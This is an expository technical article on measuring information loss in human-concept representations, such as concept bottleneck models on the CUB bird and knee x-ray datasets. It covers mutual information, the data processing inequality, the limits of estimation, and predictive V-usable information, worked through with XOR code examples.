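# Usable information and sufficiency measures for human-concept representations

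## Human-concept representations and the basic measures of information

A human-concept representation describes an input by the values of concepts that people can name and recognise. For a photograph of a bird, which a computer stores as pixel values, the representation might be the short list "black wings, medium size, cone-shaped beak". Some machine-learning models base their predictions on such lists so that people can check and correct the lists. The list holds less information than the photograph, and how much that matters depends on what someone wants to predict. Two theories help to measure the loss. The theory of sufficient statistics concerns whether a summary keeps everything relevant to a question, and the theory of usable information concerns how much a reader with limited abilities can extract from the summary.

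Much of the research uses a collection of bird photographs called CUB, which *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, gathered from Flickr. Crowdworkers answered 28 questions about each photograph, mostly about the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. Their answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 of them for belly colour. The task is to name the species, which is hard because some pairs of species, including many sparrows, look almost identical even to expert birdwatchers.

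Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a classifier that first predicts the attributes from each of these photographs, then predicts the species from those attribute predictions alone. Other groups had used the same design for faces and animals in 2009, before end-to-end neural networks became more accurate.

The attribute labels had to be cleaned first because each came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and workers disagreed over matters such as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers labeled more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow received that label. Every bird of a species therefore has the same labels, even a juvenile with different plumage or a bird whose beak is hidden behind a branch. They then kept only the 112 attributes shared by at least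 ten species. Their second dataset contains 36,369 knee x-ray observations, and radiologists graded ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, for each image individually. The target is the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale.

### The parts of a concept bottleneck model

The model is a composition of two functions, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The concept encoder $g$ takes the input $x$ and outputs $k$ numbers, one per concept. The label predictor $f$ takes those numbers and outputs $\hat{y}$, a prediction of the target variable $Y$. In the bird example, $g$ is a large image network and $f$ is a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the $k$ numbers.

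The numbers in the middle are concept scores. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder outputs a logit $\ell$, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns it into a probability. For example, a logit of 2 for "black wings" means a probability of about 0.88. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a more general notation that covers newer designs. In this notation, the encoder outputs a vector for each concept, and a separate scoring function turns the vectors into probabilities. A vector can carry much more information unrelated to the concept than a single number can.

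The true concept label $C$ for "black wings" comes from people and is 0 or 1, while the score $\hat{C}$ comes from the encoder and might be 0.88 for one crow and 0.93 for the next. The score can be wrong about the wings, and the difference between 0.88 and 0.93 can carry information that the label lacks, which researchers call leakage. A finding about the labels of a concept set therefore may not hold for the scores of a model trained on it, and researchers do not always say which of the two they measured. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard models, whose label predictor receives binary values, from soft and logit models, whose label predictor receives probabilities or logits.

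Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. Let $L_C$ be a penalty for wrong concept scores and $L_Y$ a penalty for wrong predictions of the target.

- Independent training fits $g$ to the true concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the target from the true labels, by minimising $\sum L_Y(f(c), y)$. The label predictor receives the encoder's scores only once training is over.
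- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces, by minimising $\sum L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$. Here $f$ can adapt to the encoder's habitual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising $\sum [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)]$. Mistakes about the species now change the encoder too.

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight on the concept loss in joint training. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. Joint training approaches sequential training as $\lambda$ grows. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the x-rays.

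### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one supplied by a person and recomputes the model's output. A radiologist who recognises an apparent bone spur as an artefact can correct that one score and see the new severity grade. Because the intervention changes only the model's computation, it shows how the prediction depends on the score but not whether bone spurs cause arthritis.

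For the x-rays, the true value can be entered directly because $f$ works on the same scale as the labels. This doesn't work for the sequential and joint bird models, because their label predictors take logits and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the attribute is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. They also correct related attributes together, since a person who sees a black wing knows the value of every wing-colour attribute.

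A program, rather than a radiologist or birdwatcher, made the corrections in these tests by looking up the dataset's labels. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. As expected from its training, the independently trained model did best with all ten concepts corrected and slightly worse than the others with none corrected. A joint x-ray model with $\lambda$ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values, because its scores no longer corresponded well to the concepts they were named after. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird matches the standard description of its species.

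### Entropy, mutual information and log loss

An intervention test shows whether a model responds sensibly to its concepts, but not how much those concepts reveal about the target. Measuring that requires a unit of uncertainty, and the standard one comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The definitions below follow the textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006). As an example, a toy world has four equally common species: crow, raven, cardinal and blue jay. The only concept is "black wings", which is true of the crow and the raven.

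Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before any evidence arrives:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

Four equally likely species give 2 bits, the same as two tosses of a fair coin.

Conditional entropy $H(Y|C)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $C$ is known. Either answer about the wings leaves two equally likely species, so $H(Y|C) = 1$ bit.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, $I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|C)$. In the toy world it is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. It is never negative, and it is symmetric, so the species gives as much information about the wings as the reverse.

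These quantities are averages, so a single observation can increase uncertainty even though observations reduce it on average. In one of the textbook's examples, a variable starts with 0.544 bits of uncertainty and one observation raises that to 1 bit, although the average uncertainty after an observation is 0.25 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures what a further variable adds to what one already knows:

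$$I(X;Y|C) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|X,C).$$

If a photograph $X$ always determines the species, then it adds $1 - 0 = 1$ bit for someone who already knows the wing colour. Conditioning can also raise mutual information from zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the example of two independent fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they differ. The third variable alone provides 0 bits of information about the first toss, but it provides 1 bit to someone who knows the second toss. Concepts can behave the same way, so the sum of each concept's mutual information with the target is a poor measure of the whole set's information about the target.

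Log loss scores a forecast. If the forecast gave probability $q(y)$ to the correct species $y$, the loss is $-\log_2 q(y)$, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 2 bits for 0.25, and about 0.15 bits for 0.9. Neural-network classifiers are usually trained to minimize this loss, where it is called cross-entropy.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra log loss from forecasting $q$ when the true distribution is $p$:

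$$D(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

For a fair coin, a forecaster who always says 75% heads pays 0.2075 bits more per toss than necessary.

The last two measures connect entropy to prediction. The average log loss of the forecast $q$ is $H(p) + D(p\|q)$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. So the lowest possible average loss is the entropy, and only a forecaster who states the true probabilities reaches it. On the fair coin, the biased forecaster has an average loss of $1 + 0.2075$ bits, compared with 1 bit for the honest one. Similarly, the best possible predictor of $Y$ from $C$ has an average log loss of $H(Y|C)$. Mutual information is therefore the amount by which knowing $C$ lowers the average log loss of the best possible predictor.

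"Best possible" here allows any rule, including rules that no one could compute or learn. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat minimising cross-entropy as maximising the mutual information between a representation and the target. This is correct if the network on top of the representation can express the true conditional probabilities. If it can't, its loss stays above $H(Y|C)$, and the cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the mutual information.

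### The data processing inequality

No computation on a photograph can add information about the species. Formally, if $\hat{C}$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, then

$$I(\hat{C};Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

This is the data processing inequality, and the proof takes two lines. One can split the information that $X$ and $\hat{C}$ jointly hold about $Y$ in either order:

$$I(X,\hat{C};Y) = I(\hat{C};Y) + I(X;Y|\hat{C}) = I(X;Y) + I(\hat{C};Y|X).$$

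The final term is zero because the scores add no information once the photograph is known. This leaves $I(X;Y) - I(\hat{C};Y) = I(X;Y|\hat{C})$, so the information about $Y$ that the scores lack is exactly what the photograph would add to them. A one-to-one transformation loses no information because it can be undone, so a logit and the probability computed from it are equally informative.

The inequality holds for scores because an encoder computes them from the photograph alone, but it need not hold for human labels. In the cleaned CUB data, the label for a bird's beak comes from its species even when the photograph doesn't show the beak, so the labels can contain information about the species that the image lacks. $I(C;Y)$ may then exceed $I(X;Y)$, and their difference no longer measures what the concepts omit, though the conditional quantity $I(X;Y|C)$ still does.

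### What "lost information" refers to

A claim that a concept representation loses information is incomplete without a specified target, source of comparison and reader.

The target has to be specified first because a concept can lose information that matters for one question but not for another. In the toy world, naming a species takes two bits, and "black wings" loses one of them. But the concept keeps all the information needed to tell whether the bird belongs to the crow-or-raven pair.

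The source is whatever the concepts represent. The 112 CUB attributes may lack any visible detail of the photograph that no attribute names, but compared with the original 312 attributes, they can lack only what the voting and filtering removed. One could also compare the concepts with the internal features of a trained network, or compare a model's scores with the true labels. These comparisons can give different results for the same concept set.

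The reader is the person or model, such as a linear layer or a deeper network, that must predict the target from the representation. Koh and colleagues found that the reader matters when they replaced the three-layer label predictor of their x-ray model with a linear one. Task and concept accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting the concepts helped less, and they could not explain why.

Once these are fixed, a representation can fail its reader in two ways. The first is by omitting information. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles from a set of animal concepts that lacks "scales". The missing information, $I(X;Y|C)$, measures the omission and is the same for every reader. If "black wings" is the only concept, no reader can tell a crow from a raven, however intelligent.

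A representation can also contain the answer in a form that the reader cannot use. Suppose there are two species and two concepts, all four combinations of concept values are equally common, and a bird belongs to species A when exactly one of the concepts is present. The concepts then determine the species, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear layer followed by a sigmoid can do no better than assign each species a probability of one half for every bird, which gives a log loss of 1 bit, the same as without the concepts. The usable information, which is the reduction in loss that this reader can achieve, is therefore zero. A person with a four-row table would name every bird correctly. The linear layer could too if we added a third concept, "exactly one of the two is present", even though this would not increase the mutual information. Distinguishing the crow from the raven, by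 contrast, requires a concept that adds new information from the photograph.

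## Why mutual information cannot tell readable from unreadable encodings

Adding the concept "exactly one of the two is present" helped the linear layer without changing the mutual information. An invertible transformation of a representation never changes the representation's mutual information with the target, however hard the result is to read.

The proof applies the data processing inequality twice. Let $Z$ be a representation and $g$ an invertible function, so that a second function $g^{-1}$ recovers $Z$ from $g(Z)$. Since $g$ needs nothing but $Z$ to produce its output,

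$$I(Y;g(Z)) \le I(Y;Z).$$

But $g^{-1}$ needs nothing but $g(Z)$ to produce $Z$, so the inequality also holds the other way round:

$$I(Y;Z) = I(Y;g^{-1}(g(Z))) \le I(Y;g(Z)).$$

Both can be true only if the two quantities are equal. The proof requires only that $g^{-1}$ exists, regardless of how long it takes to compute or whether anyone knows what it is.

The smallest example uses two independent fair bits, a target $Y$ and an irrelevant bit $N$. One code stores both bits unchanged. The other replaces $Y$ with $Y$ XOR $N$, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree.

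| $Y$ | $N$ | Code $(Y, N)$ | Code $(Y \text{ XOR } N, N)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each code has four different entries, so each determines $Y$ and carries 1 bit of information about it. In the first code, $Y$ is the first digit, so a linear layer can extract the whole bit. The second code poses the same problem as the two bird concepts, and a linear layer can extract nothing from it.

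One could scramble the 112 CUB attributes in the same way, by replacing each attribute except the last with a new one. The new attribute is true when exactly one of the old attribute and the next one in the original list is true. A program can recover the original list by working backwards from the last attribute, so the new list has the same mutual information with the species. But a birdwatcher who wanted to correct the new list would have to check entries such as "black wings or a cone-shaped beak, but not both".

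*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the decoding function exists but takes too much computation to use. An opponent's intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt them. The more exact version of the example uses RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Anyone can encrypt the plain text, and with unlimited computation anyone could also recover it, for instance by encrypting every possible message until one matched. The two texts therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. A person or a language-processing program can predict the label from the plain text, but can learn almost nothing about it from the encrypted text.

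Networks can produce such codes without any cryptography. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) constructs two small networks for a two-class task. The inputs fall into four equally likely regions, and the classes alternate from one region to the next. The first network's outputs for the two classes lie on opposite sides of one half, so a simple threshold separates them. The second network's output also fully determines the class, but only through a more complex rule. Both outputs carry 1 bit about the class. After thresholding at one half, the first output still carries 1 bit and the second carries none.

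This matters in practice because people train networks with mutual information as the objective. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, point out that this objective can give a tangled representation as high a score as a linearly separable one, even when the classifier that uses the representation is a logistic regression.

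### Accuracy changes while mutual information stays fixed

Several methods train an encoder without labels by maximising an estimate of mutual information, either between an input and its code or between two views of the same input. The resulting codes often work well for classification, but there were early signs that mutual information alone doesn't explain why. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) found that maximising the information between a whole input and its code was often not enough, and that it helped to maximise the average information between the code and local regions of the input.

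Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested the idea with encoders that cannot change the mutual information. They split each image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset into top and bottom halves. One encoder turned the top half into a code, and a second encoded the bottom half. Training maximised an estimate of the mutual information between the two codes, without using the digit labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the digit from the top half's code.

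Both encoders used an invertible architecture called RealNVP. Each layer leaves some of its inputs unchanged and shifts or rescales the rest by amounts that depend only on the unchanged ones. Anyone with the output can therefore compute those amounts and reverse the step. Because every layer is reversible, the true mutual information between the two codes equals that between the two half-images, whatever weights training produces. For the same reason, the top half's code always holds as much information about the digit as the top half's pixels do.

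The linear classifier's accuracy nevertheless rose during training, and so did the estimate of mutual information, although the true value could not change. Tschannen and colleagues also trained an invertible encoder of the same kind adversarially, to make the linear classifier fail, and its accuracy fell. Mutual information was constant in both cases, so it can't explain either change in accuracy.

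The baselines support the same conclusion without any invertible network. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half gets about 85% of digits right, and a network that learns from the labels gets about 94%. Both start from the same pixels, so the network gains its nine points by putting their information into a form that its last layer can use. Re-encoding can also make information harder to use. PNG compression is lossless, so the compressed bytes are exactly as informative as the pixels, but few people would want to train a classifier on them.

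These results concern one weak reader on one easy dataset. A more capable classifier might well undo the adversarial encoding, and some classifier must be able to, because the encoder is invertible. Tschannen and colleagues conclude more broadly that mutual information alone cannot explain the success of these training methods, which depends strongly on the architecture of the encoder and the form of the estimator.

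### Deterministic networks with continuous inputs

Concept scores are real numbers, and the mutual information between a real-valued score and the input can be infinite. When it is infinite for two encodings, it can't distinguish between them. Suppose the input varies continuously and a network computes a score from it deterministically. If the score is rounded into bins, each halving of the bin width adds about one bit of information about the input, because the rounded score then separates the inputs into about twice as many groups. The information grows without limit as the bins shrink.

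Amjad and Geiger prove more generally that if the input has a continuous component and the network uses a common activation function such as the sigmoid, tanh or leaky ReLU, the mutual information between the input and any hidden layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. Ordinary ReLU and step functions can give finite values, because they can map a whole range of inputs to a single output. But then the mutual information can be piecewise constant, staying the same as the weights change except for jumps at certain points.

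With a finite dataset, the mutual information between the input and a layer is constant instead of infinite. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers a tanh network with $2^{12}$ equally likely inputs. For almost all weights, different inputs produce different outputs at every layer, so each layer holds all 12 bits about the input, before training and after. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported in 2017 that this quantity falls during training, which they took as a sign that networks learn by discarding irrelevant detail. But they had rounded each neuron's output into bins. Goldfeld and colleagues show that the true value could not have fallen and that the binned value depended on the bin size. The binned estimates tracked how tightly the network clusters inputs of the same class, which is a property of the representation's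 format.

Information about the input becomes infinite here, but information about the target cannot exceed $H(Y)$, which is about 7.6 bits for 200 equally common species. It can still be just as uninformative about whether an encoding is readable. For example, if a bird model's "black wings" logit is different for each of the 11,788 photographs, a lookup table from that logit alone to species makes no mistakes on them, so the single score carries all 7.6 bits on this dataset. An untrained network would do equally well if its logits also differed. A score can therefore carry all 7.6 bits without representing wing color, and the table would be useless for a new photograph.

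Adding noise solves the problem in principle. Goldfeld and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes nearby values hard to tell apart and the mutual information finite. A little noise barely affects accuracy. On MNIST, their noiseless network made 50 validation errors on average, a network with a noise level of 0.1 made 51, and one with a noise level of 0.5 made about 2,200. Amjad and Geiger observe that the simpler of their two codes also scores better with noise, since noise is more likely to confuse classes that lie close together. The result then depends on the noise level, which amounts to an assumption about how finely the reader can distinguish values.

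Even then, the estimate takes many samples. Goldfeld and colleagues' theorem required four billion to keep the error within a tenth of the range they wanted to plot. They used four million after checking that more made no difference.

### High values that nobody can certify

Samples are a problem for mutual information more generally. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a number that, with 99% confidence, is no higher than the true mutual information. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. They prove that for $N \ge 50$ such a procedure will, with probability at least 0.96, return at most

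$$2\ln N + 5$$

nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The true value makes no difference. A million samples can certify at most about 47 bits, and certifying 200 bits would take around $10^{29}$ samples.

The argument rests on the birthday paradox. Suppose someone draws 1,000 photographs and all of them are different. The source could have hundreds of bits of entropy, or it could be a pool of 100 million equally likely photographs, with only 26.6 bits. A thousand draws from that pool would contain a repeat only about 0.5% of the time, so the sample can hardly distinguish the two cases. A cautious lower bound on the entropy therefore cannot be higher than 26.6 bits. The same limit applies to a lower bound on mutual information, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

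McAllester and Stratos also compared estimators on artificial data whose mutual information is known. They drew pairs of correlated Gaussian vectors and trained each estimator for 3,000 steps with 128 samples per step. MINE and CPC are widely used neural estimators that maximise a lower bound on mutual information. The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own method, which estimates two entropies by fitting probabilistic models and subtracts one from the other. All values are in nats.

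| True value | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

CPC stops at 4.85 because its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and $\ln 128 = 4.85$. The difference of entropies is close to the true value in every row, but it is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. On pairs of randomly shuffled news articles it gave −2.38 bits, although mutual information is never negative. McAllester and Stratos also tuned each method's settings against the true value, which is unknown for real data, so the comparison overstates how well every method would do in practice.

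Mutual information estimates can still be reliable without a guarantee. Invertible networks provide a convenient test because they transform the data thoroughly without changing the true mutual information. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) reports such tests on images and text with three invertible architectures, including RealNVP. Estimates remained reliable under all three. They were also reliable in the upper layers of deep networks, but less so in the lower ones.

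For concept representations, how much the theorem matters depends on the target. Information about the species is at most 7.6 bits, well below the theorem's limit of about 34 bits for 11,788 samples, so the theorem doesn't prevent estimating it, though the estimate may still be poor for other reasons. The theorem is a serious obstacle to estimating how much information a representation retains about the whole photograph, which could be hundreds of bits.

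### Where mutual information is the right measure

Mutual information limits how well any reader can predict. If a concept set carries 5 bits about which of 200 equally common species is present, no reader's average log loss can be lower than about 2.6 bits, whether the reader is a linear layer, a birdwatcher or some future network. Xu and colleagues argue that the data processing inequality is a poor guide to machine learning, but they accept it as the right tool for communication, where it limits how many bits can pass through a channel. The same reasoning applies to the label predictor of a concept bottleneck model.

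Mutual information also falls when information is truly lost, so it separates a message that is merely hard to read from one that nobody could ever read. If $N$ is deleted from both two-bit codes, $(Y, N)$ becomes $Y$ and still carries 1 bit about $Y$. The other code becomes $Y$ XOR $N$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever $Y$ is, so its mutual information with $Y$ falls from 1 bit to zero. This is a one-time pad, which no amount of computation can break without $N$. An RSA message keeps its full mutual information with the text because enough computation would recover it.

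Some readers have the decoding rule. The recipient of an RSA message has the private key, so for that reader the encrypted text is as good as the plain text, and a measure that rated it at zero would be wrong. Dubois and colleagues prove a corresponding result for prediction. They show that when the reader can use any prediction rule, the representations that are best by mutual information are also best for that reader. Amjad and Geiger note that whether a code counts as simple depends on the system that has to process it. A deep network that takes the scrambled CUB attributes as input could learn to unscramble them, and a birdwatcher could also do so if given the rule and enough time.

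This invariance is often desirable, and Goldfeld and colleagues count it among the reasons mutual information is an appealing measure. A measure of what the concepts leave out should not change when someone converts a logit into a probability. But the proof of invariance applies equally to this harmless conversion and to RSA encryption.

A low $I(C;Y)$, reliably measured, is enough to show that the concepts are inadequate for the target, and a better reader won't help. A high value shows only that the information is present in some form, not that the representation is readable. Someone who takes the first digit as the value of $Y$ will always be right with the code $(Y, N)$ but only half the time with $(Y \text{ XOR } N, N)$, though each code carries 1 bit about $Y$.

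## Usable information: measuring what a limited reader can extract

Mutual information gives the codes $(Y, N)$ and $(Y \text{ XOR } N, N)$ the same score because it places no limit on the prediction rules a reader can use. Xu and colleagues keep the comparison of log losses but allow only the rules that a particular reader can use. They call the result predictive V-information, and later papers often call it usable information.

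### The definition

A prediction rule $f$ takes a list of concept values $c$ and outputs a probability for each possible value of the target. The probability it gives to the value $y$ is $f[c](y)$. The rule must also make a forecast, $f[\varnothing]$, when it receives no concepts. For the birds, that forecast might be the frequency of each species.

The predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of rules that the reader can use. If the reader is a linear layer, the family contains one rule for every setting of the layer's weights. Xu and colleagues impose one condition on the family, which they call optional ignorance. If any rule in the family can output a forecast $P$, the family must also contain a rule that outputs $P$ for every input and when there is no input. This lets the reader ignore the concepts, which a linear layer can do by setting their weights to zero and keeping only the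 constant term. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) states that most neural networks meet the condition as long as training can change all their weights. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) adds that human learners meet it too.

The predictive entropy is the lowest average log loss that the family allows, with or without the concepts:

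$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|C) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[C](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right].$$

The symbol inf stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound. It takes the place of a minimum because the family may contain rules that come ever closer to some loss without any rule that reaches it. Usable information is the difference between the two entropies:

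$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|C).$$

The expectation is over the true distribution of concepts and targets, so the reader's estimate of its own performance does not affect the result.

### Mutual information and variance explained as special cases

If the family contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. An unrestricted reader can forecast the true probabilities, so its lowest average log loss is $H(Y|C)$ with the concepts and $H(Y)$ without them. The difference is $I(C;Y)$.

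At the other extreme, a reader who can only make constant forecasts gains nothing from any representation.

A linear regression lies between the two. Suppose the target is a number, such as the severity of arthritis, and every forecast is a bell curve with a fixed variance of one half, centred on a linear function of the concepts plus a constant. The log loss of such a forecast, in nats, is the squared distance between the target and the centre of the curve, plus a constant. Without concepts, the best centre is the mean, and the average squared distance is the variance of $Y$. With concepts, it is the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. The constants cancel, so

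$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y) = \text{Var}(Y) - \text{unexplained variance} = R^2 \cdot \text{Var}(Y),$$

where $R^2$ is the fraction of variance explained. If severity has a variance of 1 and the regression leaves 0.16, the usable information is 0.84.

This version depends on the units of the target. Measuring severity in half-grades would multiply the result by four, although $R^2$ would stay at 0.84. One remedy is to divide by the variance and report $R^2$, as *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) does to measure how much text helps a linear model forecast a time series. Another is to let the reader choose the width of its bell curves as well as their centres. The usable information is then $\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}$, which is 1.32 bits in the arthritis example regardless of the units.

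### The XOR codes for a logistic reader

The two-bit codes show how the definition separates a readable encoding from an unreadable one. Suppose the reader is a linear layer followed by a sigmoid. It assigns $Y = 1$ the probability $\sigma(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the code's two digits. Without the code, its best forecast is 50%, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = 1$ bit for both codes.

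In the plain code, $c_1$ is $Y$ itself. Set $w_1 = 2t$, $w_2 = 0$ and $b = -t$. The logit is then $t$ when $Y$ is 1 and $-t$ when $Y$ is 0, so the correct answer always receives probability $\sigma(t)$. The log loss is $\log_2(1+e^{-t})$, which is 0.45 bits for $t = 1$, about 0.01 bits for $t = 5$, and less than 0.0001 bits for $t = 10$. The loss approaches zero as $t$ grows, though no finite weights bring it to exactly zero. Hence $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|C) = 0$, and the usable information is 1 bit as a limit.

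In the scrambled code, let $A = Y \text{ XOR } N$ be the first digit and $N$ the second. The correct answers for the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Define the margin as the logit when the correct answer is 1, and as minus the logit when it is 0. The four margins are

$$-b, \qquad b + w_2, \qquad b + w_1, \qquad -b - w_1 - w_2,$$

and they add up to zero for every choice of weights. The log loss at margin $m$ is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, a convex function, so the average of the four losses is at least the loss at the average margin. The average margin is zero, where the loss is 1 bit. No weights can therefore do better than a forecast of 50% every time, and the usable information is exactly zero.

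A reader can guess better than chance even when usable information is zero. With $w_1 = w_2 = 2$ and $b = -1$, the logistic reader favours the correct answer for three of the four codes. But its most confident prediction, for code 11, is wrong, and its average loss is 1.44 bits. A reader that used the same cut-off but could assign one suitable probability to the codes on each side would extract 0.31 bits.

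If the logistic reader also receives a third number, the product $AN$, which is 1 only when both digits are 1, it can recover the full bit, as with the plain code. Since $Y = A + N - 2AN$, the logit $t(2A + 2N - 4AN - 1)$ equals $t$ when $Y$ is 1 and $-t$ when $Y$ is 0.

| Reader | Usable bits in $(Y, N)$ | Usable bits in $(Y \text{ XOR } N, N)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecasts only | 0 | 0 |
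| Logistic | 1 | 0 |
| Linear cut-off with one probability on each side | 1 | 0.31 |
| Logistic, with the product of the two digits | 1 | 1 |
| Unrestricted | 1 | 1 |

A logistic reader of $(A, N, AN)$ can make exactly the same forecasts as a reader of $(A, N)$ that multiplies the digits itself. Since the product can be counted as part of either the representation or the reader, a claim about how usable a representation is needs to specify what belongs to each.

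### Properties that carry over and properties that don't

Usable information is never negative. Optional ignorance guarantees that the family contains a rule that, when given the concepts, still makes the best forecast possible without them, so concepts cannot raise the lowest possible loss. By a similar argument, usable information is zero when the concepts are independent of the target.

Both properties can fail without the condition. Suppose the target is true 90% of the time and the only concept is an irrelevant fair coin, coded 0 or 1. A logistic reader with no constant term must forecast 50% whenever the coin shows 0. Its average loss is at least 0.73 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for forecasting 90% without seeing the coin, so its usable information would be −0.27 bits. Conversely, if the reader could forecast 90% only when it received some input and had to forecast 50% otherwise,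 the irrelevant coin would appear to provide 0.53 bits.

If the reader can state the true base rates, usable information is at most the mutual information, because $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = H(Y)$ while $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|C)$ is at least $H(Y|C)$. The difference is the unusable information, which the concepts contain but the reader cannot extract. A linear layer with a constant term and a softmax output can state the base rates, but some readers can't. For example, a reader might be able to forecast only 0%, 50% or 100% when the target is true 90% of the time and the concept is a perfect copy of the target. Without the concept, this reader has to forecast 50% and loses 1 bit. With it, the reader loses nothing, so the usable information is 1 bit although the mutual information is only 0.47 bits. If the reader could also forecast 90%, the usable information would fall to 0.47 bits. A larger family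 can therefore have less usable information. Its loss is never higher, but it may improve the forecast without concepts more than the forecast with them.

Unlike mutual information, usable information is not symmetric. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, cryptographers assume, infeasible to reverse. A reader limited to fast computations can predict the output from the input but not the input from the output. The scrambled code is a smaller example. A logistic reader extracts nothing about $Y$ from the code, but a linear layer with a softmax output extracts 1 bit about the code from $Y$, because knowing $Y$ narrows the four possible codes to two.

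The asymmetry breaks the chain rule $H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)$. With Shannon entropy, the total uncertainty is the same whichever variable is predicted first. These linear readers have 2 bits of uncertainty about the scrambled code and 1 bit about $Y$ given the code, for a total of 3 bits. If they predict $Y$ first, they have 1 bit of uncertainty about $Y$ and 1 bit about the code given $Y$, for a total of 2 bits, which is the true joint entropy. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that order matters for real models too, since language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse. Because the chain rule fails, derivations that split information into parts, such as the proof of the data processing inequality, do not generally carry over to usable information.

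The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information either. The product $AN$ is a function of $A$ and $N$, so it cannot add mutual information, yet it raised the logistic reader's usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, in violation of the inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say that nothing violates the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is over wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true. It implies that no transformation of a concept set can raise usable information above $I(C;Y)$ for a reader who can state the base rates.

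Processing also adds no usable information if the reader could have performed the same step itself. For example, rescaling concepts or replacing them with weighted sums doesn't help a linear reader, because its weights can already account for those steps. But a sigmoid is not linear, so even converting a logit into a probability can change what a linear reader extracts. This is a drawback compared with mutual information, which the conversion leaves unchanged.

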